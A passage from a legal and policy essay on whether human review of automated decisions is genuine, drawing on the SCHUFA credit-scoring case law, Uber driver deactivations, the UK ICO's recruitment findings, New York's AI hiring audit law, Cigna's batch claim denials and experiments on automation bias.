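- **A decision.** The judges held that the concept is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- **Solely automated processing.** It was common ground that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question put to the judges already described the calculation as automated. They treated the condition as met.
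- **A legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asked a bank for a loan, too low a score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The score therefore played "a determining role".

The judges concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates such a score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. On SCHUFA's narrower reading, the score would be only a preparatory act and the bank's refusal the only decision. The judges wrote in paragraph 61 that this reading would create "a risk of circumventing Article 22" and a gap in people's legal protection.

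The Court of Justice reasoned by function, attaching the legal duties to the step that determined the outcome, whoever signed the refusal. In Ramsay, the House of Lords had read several steps of a tax scheme as one transaction. The Court of Justice instead kept the two steps apart and treated the earlier one, the calculation of the score, as the "decision". If it had merged them, it would have had to ask whether a bank employee's part in the combined process was meaningful. Because no person takes part in calculating the score, an employee who later approves the refusal does not make the score less automated. The employee's work matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relied on the score.

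The CJEU confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. SCHUFA's scores are therefore unlawful when lenders rely on them heavily, unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court had identified only one possible basis for an exception, a German statute on the use of credit scores, and doubted that the statute was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

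If the Rotterdam employer bought its scores from a recruitment company, that company would, under the reasoning in SCHUFA, be making automated decisions about applicants, and the recruiter's click would not change that. The position would be less clear if the employer ran the software itself, because paragraph 61 refers expressly to situations with three parties, and the argument about the missing explanation is weaker when one firm both calculates and uses the score. The court also did not have to decide what "solely" means when a human reviews a case, because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated.

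### How strongly is "strongly"?

Lenders can respond to the judgment by adding other factors to their decisions, but this may change very little. A bank might award up to 70 points for the credit score, 20 for income and 10 for time in the same job, and lend to anyone with at least 60. An applicant who gets 25 points for her credit score can reach at most 55, whatever her income and time in the job. The bank can truthfully report that it considered three factors, even though her credit score alone ruled her out. For an applicant who gets 45 points for the credit score, the result depends on income and time in the job.

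The same score can therefore be decisive for one applicant and not for another at a single bank. *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), a commentary by Nathan Genicot published a week after the judgment, notes that lenders also differ from one another. One bank may use a score as its only criterion while another weighs it alongside other factors, so the agency may be making a decision in the first case but not in the second. Yet the agency has to give people certain information before it processes their data, when it cannot know how a customer will use the score. Genicot suggested treating every credit score as a decision. He pointed to American law, which makes agencies disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone uses the scores.

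Other critics doubted the facts the judgment relied on. Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at a firm that advises businesses, write in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that, in their experience, credit agencies typically insist in their contracts that lenders should not base a decision on the score alone. They therefore think the judgment rests on "a questionable premise" and reject the view that it will affect all providers of predictive AI.

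They are right that the Court of Justice did not test the facts. In a preliminary ruling, it interprets EU law on the facts that the national court supplies, so it took the finding about refusals as given. But the contract terms are weak evidence against that finding, because they set out what lenders should do and the judgment depends on what lenders actually do. The car cleaners in Autoclenz also had contracts that described an arrangement nobody followed.

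German courts have since disagreed about who must prove reliance on the score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a review of the case law about two years after the judgment, describes these rulings:

| Court | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court, May 2024 | An abstract risk that the score would be decisive | Ban on automated scoring of the claimant |
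| Bamberg Regional Court, March 2025 | A score that clearly shaped decisions, even if lenders had other reasons | Similar ban; €1,000 in damages |
| Bayreuth Regional Court, April 2025 | A presumption of reliance, which SCHUFA could rebut | €3,000 in damages for several violations |
| Munich Higher Regional Court, February 2025 | Specific proof that the score determined an individual decision | Claim failed |
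| Nuremberg Higher Regional Court, June 2025 | Specific proof that the score determined an individual decision | Claim failed |

SCHUFA announced appeals against the three rulings it lost. The Bayreuth court had reasoned that businesses pay for scores because they use them, and that in high-volume lending a bad score almost always leads to refusal. The claimant had also submitted loan refusals, some of which mentioned the score. The higher courts answered that the Court of Justice had created no general presumption, and that German lending law requires banks to look at income and assets. That requirement gives reason to expect that banks considered other factors, but it doesn't establish how much those factors counted.

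In a ruling published in Bavaria's legal database, a court held that a claimant must prove that particular refusals rested decisively on the score, and that suspicion is not enough (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). Another ruling held that a person has no right to learn the scoring logic unless Article 22 applies (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). A claimant may therefore need evidence of the score's role to get the information that would help her prove it. A presumption like Bayreuth's, or the one in Colorado's draft rules, avoids this problem by requiring proof from the businesses that have the records.

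OQ eventually won. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the Wiesbaden court gave its final ruling in late 2025, on a €5,000 loan she had applied for in July 2018. The lender, TeamBank, had requested a SCHUFA score for every application but described it as one of many factors, including income and existing debts. The court still applied Article 22, partly because SCHUFA had a special scoring model for TeamBank's riskier borrowers. The special model is good evidence that the score mattered to TeamBank, but weaker evidence that the score decided OQ's application.

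The court told the Hessian authority to make SCHUFA explain her individual score and rank the data by their influence on it. The court drew on a second Court of Justice judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), from February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A firm that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which balances the two sides' interests. The judgment makes an automated decision easier to challenge, but the person must first show that the decision was automated.

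PayTechLaw also advises lenders on staying outside Article 22. It recommends that those who want to avoid a "determining role" show a holistic assessment in which the score plays only a supporting part, possibly with documented human involvement. A lender could follow this advice by weighing each applicant's circumstances, or just by adding two fields to a form. In a recent Berlin dispute, a solar-panel company had written guidelines and an internal review department, and considered home ownership and technical feasibility as well as credit scores. But it told a customer that it could not offer him a contract because of his SCHUFA score, according to PPC Land's *Solar firm loses GDPR fight over Schufa checks run before site visits*. The case is only indirect evidence on Article 22, because he complained mainly that the company had run the check without his agreement, but a refusal letter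 can reveal more about the weight of a score than a list of factors does.

German legislators have worked on a new section 37a of the federal data protection act, which would authorise credit scoring under Article 22's exception for national laws. It was still a proposal when PayTechLaw reviewed the cases. If it became law, agencies could score people openly, with safeguards, and would have less reason to argue about how much influence their scores have.

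### Cases that examined the reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the role of human reviewers in April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company argued that a specialist team had investigated and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted that argument in 2021.

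The appeal judges found that Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not adequately explained the reviewers' qualifications or level of knowledge, or shown that they spoke to the drivers before deactivating them. The court judged the quality of the review by who had done it and what they had done, and did not need an override rate. Uber lost largely because it held the evidence and produced too little of it. The same lack of evidence would have defeated a German claimant who cannot see how a bank makes its decisions.

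The court had less need to examine human judgment in a companion case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola's system deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips it classed as invalid, and the company could not identify anyone who assessed those deductions first. The judges also examined the fraud scores and earnings profiles that influenced which trips drivers received. Nobody is asked to approve such profiles as decisions, so a test based only on final human approval would miss them.

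The Austrian job-centre case is closer to the Rotterdam example, because a public official meets the person the software has scored. Austria's employment service, the AMS, developed an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups that would affect the support they received. The data protection authority banned it in 2020. A federal court overturned the ban, reasoning that human advisers made the final decisions and were instructed and trained not to adopt the algorithm's results uncritically.

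Two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside the lower court's ruling. It held that if the calculated chance played a determining role in how advisers treated jobseekers, the calculation could itself be an automated decision. The lower court therefore had to establish how much influence the result actually had, and could not rely on the advisers' formal responsibility alone. The Supreme Administrative Court did not find that the advisers simply approved the results, but it extended the reasoning in SCHUFA to an organisation that both calculates a score and acts on it, as an employer with its own software does.

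In August 2026 the Dutch authority imposed the largest penalty under Article 22, fining Uber €824,990,000 for decisions made between 2018 and 2022. Software had temporarily deactivated drivers on suspicion of fraud or for low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber replied that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

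The fine gives firms a reason not to automate openly without meeting the conditions, but it may do less to discourage them from using a nominal reviewer. The authority's deputy chair said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", which a firm could take as a reason to have someone simply look at them. The authority's draft guidance requires more than that, but the Uber case doesn't show how strictly the authority would apply it to a reviewer who spends five seconds on each driver.

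### Britain's criteria for meaningful involvement

In Britain, where the statute itself refers to meaningful human involvement, the regulator's draft guidance of March 2026, in the chapter ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), asks that a human reviewer:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
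- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have no meaningful human involvement. The same is true of rejections that an employer approves in bulk, even if it reads a few borderline files carefully. Review also has to happen before the firm applies the decision. In one of the draft's examples, a bank sets credit limits by algorithm and a person reviews a case only if the customer challenges it, which is too late.

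The ICO does not count designing a system as human involvement in its decisions, because designers work long before the system processes a particular applicant's data and cannot influence her case. Typing her data into the system doesn't count either. If design or data entry did count, firms could argue that no software makes solely automated decisions, since people build all software and usually enter its data.

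The draft leaves room for human rules that software merely applies. If a shop decides which payment cards it accepts and a terminal rejects the others, the shop made the decision. An employer could say the same of a requirement that every warehouse supervisor hold a forklift licence. It could also try this argument for "reject everyone scoring below 60", since a manager chose the number, but the argument should probably fail because the score evaluates the applicant and the draft treats evaluation of personal information as the mark of a decision. But a firm could break an assessment into dozens of simple rules, each approved by a person, and it is harder to say when their combined effect becomes an evaluation.

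Another of the ICO's examples may be too generous. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, but does not say whether the manager considered a reason for the lateness or ever decided against a warning. McBarnet's account of advisers who turn examples into rules suggests that firms will cite this example. The ICO does expect organisations to record how the human took part, so an inspector would at least have a record to examine.

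The final guidance on AI and automated decisions had not appeared by mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Hogan Lovells (2026), a law firm, had expected the guidance in the summer. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions (DCMS, 2026, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*). *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), the commission's report on online advertising, still listed the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. The commission also plans a statutory code of practice and was collecting evidence on AI agents for it until 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

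Firms do not yet have a settled practice to follow. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Which disputes reach a court

Litigation is useful for settling what a rule means and can sometimes show how one company worked. In Amsterdam, it showed how little Uber could prove about its reviewers. But it is poor evidence of how common nominal review is, because the cases that reach judgment are unusual.

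People have to know they have something to contest. The Dutch authority found that nearly two in five residents did not know about their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land. The drivers whose complaints led to the 2026 fine knew their accounts had stopped working, could compare experiences with colleagues, and had a human rights organisation to bring 171 complaints together. A rejected job applicant usually has none of these advantages.

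Cases also tend to involve the facts that claimants can establish most easily. OQ could show that SCHUFA calculated scores automatically because SCHUFA agreed that it did. The Dutch authority could rely on the fact that no people were involved in the process. A carefully designed process with a trained reviewer, a log of ten-second approvals and a few overrides would be harder to challenge. Firms may use such processes even though none appears in the case law.

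Even a successful case may come too late to guide anyone's behaviour. More than seven years passed between OQ's loan application and the Wiesbaden ruling, which SCHUFA could still appeal. By then the company had announced that it would replace the disputed scoring system, which could draw on more than 250 factors, with one that uses twelve published criteria.

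## What firms have done under existing AI rules

Studies of ordinary firms can cover some of what court cases miss. Britain's data protection regulator, American journalists and researchers in New York have each examined organisations that use software to make or guide decisions about people. They found many that treated a rule as not applying to them, and one that did hardly any reviewing to meet a requirement for human review.

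When a firm says that people make its decisions, three explanations often look the same to an outsider. The firm may have added the people to escape a rule (deliberate avoidance), it may sincerely but wrongly believe that their part is large enough (honest misclassification), or the people may really be deciding.

### New York's missing audit reports

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a notice to candidates and a yearly bias audit, which compares how hiring software treats candidates of different sexes and races. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how many of these audits and notices a job seeker could find. They started mainly from employers that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, removed those far from the city and drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the employers'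 websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes per employer.

| | Employers | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues found no report for about 95% of these employers, but they don't treat that figure as the rate of lawbreaking. They call the situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a breach. The law covers a tool only if its output carries enough weight in the decision. Each employer judges that for itself and doesn't have to publish or file its reasoning. An employer with no visible report may have no such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its software isn't covered. It may also be waiting for an auditor, withholding a bad result,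 sending notices privately, or hiding the report deep in its website.

Suppose that 100 of the 267 employers with New York jobs used scoring software, and that the law covered all 14 that had reports. If the score outweighed every other factor at only 20 of the 100, then 14 of 20 covered employers complied, or 70%. If it did so at all 100, the compliance rate was only 14%, though the students would have found the same 14 reports.

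Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed employers to check the results. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Those replies are consistent with all three explanations, and also with the employers having no software at all. Employers that were unsure of their own position also had little reason to answer. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students could not see notices that employers send only to applicants, because they did not apply for any of the jobs.

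Some evidence suggests that employers held back bad results. The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, which divide one group's selection or scoring rate by that of the most successful group. Only nine were below 0.8, the level below which American regulators suspect discrimination. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. If the law covered their tools, these clients broke it by not publishing. The city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, whereas publishing a low ratio can invite a discrimination claim.

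A longer search also failed to establish how many employers the law covers. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, but the law does not cover software that only stores and sorts applications, so the 98% is not a count of covered employers.

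Employers could certainly learn how to avoid New York City's AI bias audit law. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC’s AI bias audit law* explains that employers whose human managers play the predominant role "can properly note that they are not covered". This is a fair summary of the law, and an employer could avoid coverage by giving managers more say or just by overstating their role.

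Other employers stopped using the software. One told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some had given them up entirely, even without enforcement. This isn't arbitrage if people then read the applications. Some reports may therefore be missing because the law changed employers' behaviour.

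### What the city's inspectors could see

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. One possible reason appears in the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's summary for a consultancy, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

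The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. This is good evidence that the department's checks were weak, but not about employers that wrongly exempted themselves. The 32 came from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits, so they had already accepted that the law might apply to them. An employer that had exempted itself on the grounds that its managers made the final decisions would not have been on those lists.

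The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But with a broken complaints line and that kind of sample, it would probably have seen little evidence even if many employers were breaking the law. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the software, which could reveal how managers use a score. It declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up ways to find violations without relying on complaints.

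Enforcement may have changed since. In August, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. By November the department had a bigger budget, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly a senior federal consumer protection official. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

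### British employers and "decision support"

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on talks with more than 30 employers, who described their recruitment processes between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions.

Most of the employers disagreed, calling their systems decision support because a manager chose the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, describes the usual arrangement, in which software gives each candidate a "fit" score and a hiring manager looks at the scores on a dashboard and picks who goes through to the next stage. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

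In the ICO's illustration, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. The Rotterdam employer could end up in the same position without planning to, if it instructed its recruiter properly but assigned far too many files. In another ICO example, there are 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Reading each for ten minutes would take 1,667 hours, or about a year's work for one person.

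The ICO's *Key findings* offers a little evidence about motive. Organisations that intended to keep their processing outside the rules on automated decisions struggled to combine efficiency with real human involvement in every case, most noticeably when rejecting people. Some employers therefore knew when the rules applied and wanted to stay outside them. That isn't avoidance in itself, because the law lets employers do this by using reviewers who are really involved in the decisions. The ICO does not say how many of these employers knew that their reviewers were falling short.

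Other details suggest that the misclassification was honest. Many of the employers already had procedures for contesting recruitment decisions and getting a person to step in, so they would have saved less by disguising automation than an employer with no such procedures. Candidates still lost out because, although they could see that software was involved, the privacy notices seldom explained in enough detail how it used their information or whether it made the decision.

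The ICO's report is much better evidence of how misclassification happens than of how often it does. The employers volunteered, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation. It named no employers, gave no count for each kind of practice and did not study what happened to candidates. Volunteers may be more careful than other employers, which would mean practice elsewhere is worse, but employers worried about their own systems may also have been more eager to talk.

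The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Some may have meant simple filters, which the ICO does not count as decisions, such as rejecting anyone without the right to work in Britain.

### How the definition lowers the count

Few British businesses report using automated decision-making. In a 2024 government survey cited in the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 1% of British businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using it. The figure was 10% among businesses with at least 250 employees.

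Because the legal definition leaves out decisions with meaningful human involvement, anyone answering that survey has to judge whether the firm's own reviewers are meaningfully involved. A firm that overrates its reviewers will leave itself out of the count. The assessment notes that many organisations call their systems "AI-enabled analytics" or "decision support". Suppose 100 large firms score people with software, and staff really review the results at 50 of them, click through at 40, and don't look at all at ten. If the 40 sincerely call their systems decision support, the survey will report that 10% of the firms make solely automated decisions, although half of them do.

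The ICO infers that the figure is low because many systems "retain a level of human involvement", not because firms do without automation. It is surely right about automation but too generous about human involvement, since its own recruitment report found that people's involvement in that process was often not meaningful.

The assessment also cites a Bank of England survey that used a broader definition. It found that 55% of financial firms' AI applications involved automated decision-making, while only 2% of such uses were fully autonomous. These are shares of applications in one industry, not businesses, so they can't be compared directly with the 1%, but they show how much the result depends on whether a survey counts software that shares a decision with a person.

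Asking firms whether they review AI output does not help much. In another government survey, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, 67% reported significant checking and 2% had no oversight. The manager who glances at the red candidates could honestly say he checks the output. Experiments have also found that even people who try to check software tend to rely on it too much.

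### Clinical software that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets several conditions. For instance, it must not analyse medical images or certain signals, and it must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. The developer does not have to show that any doctor actually carries out this review.

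Duke University's hospital in North Carolina tried to fit its Sepsis Watch system within this exemption. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors can easily miss in its early stages. From 2018, a deep-learning model estimated the risk of sepsis for patients in the emergency department. Nurses monitored the results and phoned the doctor about worrying cases, and the doctor decided what to do. Duke presented the system as support for the doctor's decision, not as a diagnosis.

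Sepsis Watch fit the exemption awkwardly because nobody can easily trace how a deep-learning model reached a particular estimate. The doctor could review the patient's chart but not the model's reasoning. Still, the doctor could examine the patient and talk to a nurse by phone, which is far more than the Rotterdam recruiter could do. Sepsis Watch arguably strained the exemption's wording while achieving much of its purpose, which is the reverse of creative compliance.

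The FDA later narrowed the exemption in guidance issued in September 2022. It warned about automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much, and classified software that raises an alarm about conditions such as sepsis as a device. Software that offers a list of options could be exempt, but software that gives one specific answer could not. A developer could have responded by turning its answer into a ranked list, although the doctor would see the same suggestion at the top.

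In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this distinction. Under its current guidance, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions, including that professionals can review the basis for the recommendation. The change removes a reason to pad an answer with alternatives, but the exemption still depends on how the developer designs and describes the software. The Duke case can't show how many developers have used the exemption to avoid FDA review.

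### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

Many American states, by contrast, require a doctor to be involved before a health insurer refuses to pay for care as medically unnecessary. The insurer therefore cannot declare its process automated and comply with other duties instead. In the earlier cost model, firms had the strongest incentive to fake a review under this kind of requirement.

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest insurers, used a system called PXDX to check whether it would pay for the test or procedure on a claim given the patient's diagnosis. If not, a company doctor could sign the refusal as part of a batch, without opening the patient's file. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

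Even if the doctors spent more time on difficult cases than on others, this average leaves little room for careful work. They spent about 100 hours in total, enough to give two minutes each to at most 1% of the claims if they spent no time on the rest.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was a simple code-matching tool and not AI, that it got doctors paid faster for common, inexpensive tests, and that it did not keep anyone from getting care, because patients had already had the tests. These points matter for judging the harm, though a patient may still be left with the bill, but they do not suggest that a doctor considered each claim. If matching the codes settles the question, the doctor's signature only satisfies the rule that requires a doctor.

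The records therefore nearly rule out genuine human involvement, unlike the New York and British evidence, but they don't settle whether Cigna avoided the rule deliberately. A former official told the reporters that staff had thought the method might fall into a legal grey area and had sent it to the company's lawyers, who approved it. This shows that Cigna knew the method's legality was in question, but a company that sincerely wanted to know whether it was legal would also have asked its lawyers.

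Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge let part of the case continue. In a similar case in Minnesota, patients allege that UnitedHealth, another large insurer, used a tool called nH Predict to cut off payment for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge allowed breach of contract claims to proceed, partly because the insurance documents said that clinical staff or doctors would make the decisions. Both judges ruled only on whether the claims could proceed and did not determine what the reviewers had done.

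States have written stricter rules. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to make any refusal based on medical necessity, and to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such refusal individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. A doctor who signs a batch of refusals without reading them would break either rule, but a regulator would need records like those the journalists obtained to prove the violation.

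### Records that would tell the explanations apart

Most of this evidence concerns what firms published or told someone. The records that would separate the three explanations are mostly inside the firms:

| Record | Deliberate avoidance | Honest misclassification | Genuine involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and emails from when the firm added the reviewer | Discuss escaping the rule, with little on how to review | Assume that the reviewer will decide | Set out what to read and allow time for it |
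| Logs of files opened and time spent | Few files opened | Few files opened, especially for low scores | Files opened at all score levels |
| Deliberate errors placed among the cases | Reviewers miss most of them | Reviewers miss most of them | Reviewers catch many of them |
| Changes after a regulator's warning | Better paperwork, same reviewing | Real review, or open automation | Little needs to change |

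The logs and planted errors can show whether review is real, which is what matters most to an applicant. They can't show whether a firm was avoiding the rules or made an honest mistake, since a reviewer who reads nothing leaves the same log either way. To tell the difference, an investigator needs evidence of the firm's plans or its reaction to a warning, and lawyers' advice is usually confidential. A short review time also doesn't prove that the review was fake, because a recruiter can properly reject someone without a required licence in a few seconds.

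In New York, there is no record of how much weight each employer gives to the score. A regulator could partly infer it from outcomes. If candidates who score 60 usually reach an interview and those who score 59 almost never do, the cut-off probably determines who is interviewed, even if the employer says its managers decide. People who read the applications would rarely treat two nearly identical groups so differently. The regulator would need the scores and outcomes of rejected candidates, which the law does not require employers to publish.

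Britain's change in the law could provide evidence about why employers used nominal reviewers, because they have gained less from doing so since February 2026. If employers had been using them mainly to escape the old restrictions, some should now drop them and tell candidates that software decides. Employers that had sincerely misjudged their processes would have no reason to change until someone pointed out the mistake, as the ICO did in March. Records from the weeks between the legal change and the ICO's findings would be especially useful, if employers have kept them.

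## Experiments and tests of whether human review is real

An inspector with full access to an employer's records would still have to decide what those records proved about its reviewers. A recruiter can open every file, spend minutes on each and sincerely try to judge it, and still make the decision the software recommended. This over-reliance is the automation bias that the FDA warned about in clinical software.

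Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. Suppose the Rotterdam applicant has run a warehouse for ten years, but the software misread the dates on her CV. A recruiter who doesn't check the dates because the software flagged no problem makes an omission error. One who reads the correct dates but still rejects her because of her low score makes a commission error. Neither is quite the same as nominal review, which can also harm the applicant, because a nominal reviewer hardly looks at the case and a biased one may look carefully.

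Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. They object that the Act makes the company that builds the system responsible for keeping overseers aware of this bias, although their employer controls some of its causes, such as how work is organised.

### Green's sceptical case

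Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials kept their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argued that all three approaches depend on people telling good algorithmic advice from bad, and that people do this badly.

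Green's evidence included both misplaced trust in algorithms and misguided overrides. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, typically to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing, and their overrides were often harsher when the defendant was Black. Green added that requiring oversight can do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets an agency blame the junior employee who was supposed to catch the algorithm's mistakes. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm.

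Green acknowledged some evidence that human review can catch errors. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scored reports of neglect. Poor results across many settings also leave open whether some kinds of review work, and later experiments provide more evidence on that question.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people recruited online in the United States to shortlist candidates for various jobs. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were White, two similarly qualified ones were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants did one round alone and three with simulated AI recommendations. For highly paid jobs, the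 results were:

| AI recommendations | Chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favouring White candidates | 75% |
| White candidates only | 90% |
| Moderately favouring non-White candidates | 25% |
| Non-White candidates only | 9% |

In the moderate conditions, the AI favoured one group about 74% of the time, and participants copied it almost exactly. Some participants who called the recommendations poor still moved towards them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand, like those used in workplace bias training, seemed to shift choices by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. An employer that cites such training as proof of careful review would be relying on weak evidence.

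These are large effects, but the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment is better evidence that people follow AI recommendations in close calls than that they accept obvious mistakes. Some participants were also careless, and Wilson and colleagues discarded 15% of the rounds because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended.

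Professionals behaved very differently in an experiment by the European Commission's research centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each person made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant had done well in an earlier task. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and a third had advice from an AI that ignored both.

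Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Overriding it did not protect applicants from discrimination. Participants who decided alone favoured women, while those advised by the discriminatory AI favoured men. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. An employer with these reviewers could truthfully report that they overruled the software in almost half of all cases.

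Wilson's participants mostly followed the AI and Gaudeul's mostly didn't, but neither group was good at telling sound advice from unsound. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026) describes a study by Sele and Chugunova with a similar result, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. The later work supports Green on this point.

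### Review that helped

*The Power of Disagreement* reports a field experiment on lending in which loan evaluators working with an algorithm made better decisions than either made alone. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. One of the researchers, Tian Lu, said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was usually right and that the gain came from correcting fairly few errors. Evaluators who saw the reasons did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they were better at disagreeing in the right cases, such as when the factors it highlighted didn't fit together. They turned away fewer good borrowers and did not approve significantly more of the risky ones. When evaluators disagreed too much, their decisions got worse.

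*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI help with a more clerical task. A court can give a default judgment against a debtor who doesn't respond to a lawsuit if the creditor's papers meet certain requirements. People checked those requirements with and without an AI assistant that supplied citations. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time per requirement by more than a quarter. They also made 62% fewer errors with the assistant when checking the balance owed.

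Reviewers in both studies had something specific to check, such as a date in a document or a reason that didn't fit the case. Wilson's participants had to choose between similar candidates, and nothing in the résumés could prove the AI wrong. Two studies can't establish that this explains the difference, but they suggest that employers should show recruiters why the software scored a candidate low and where in the résumé to look, as well as the score.

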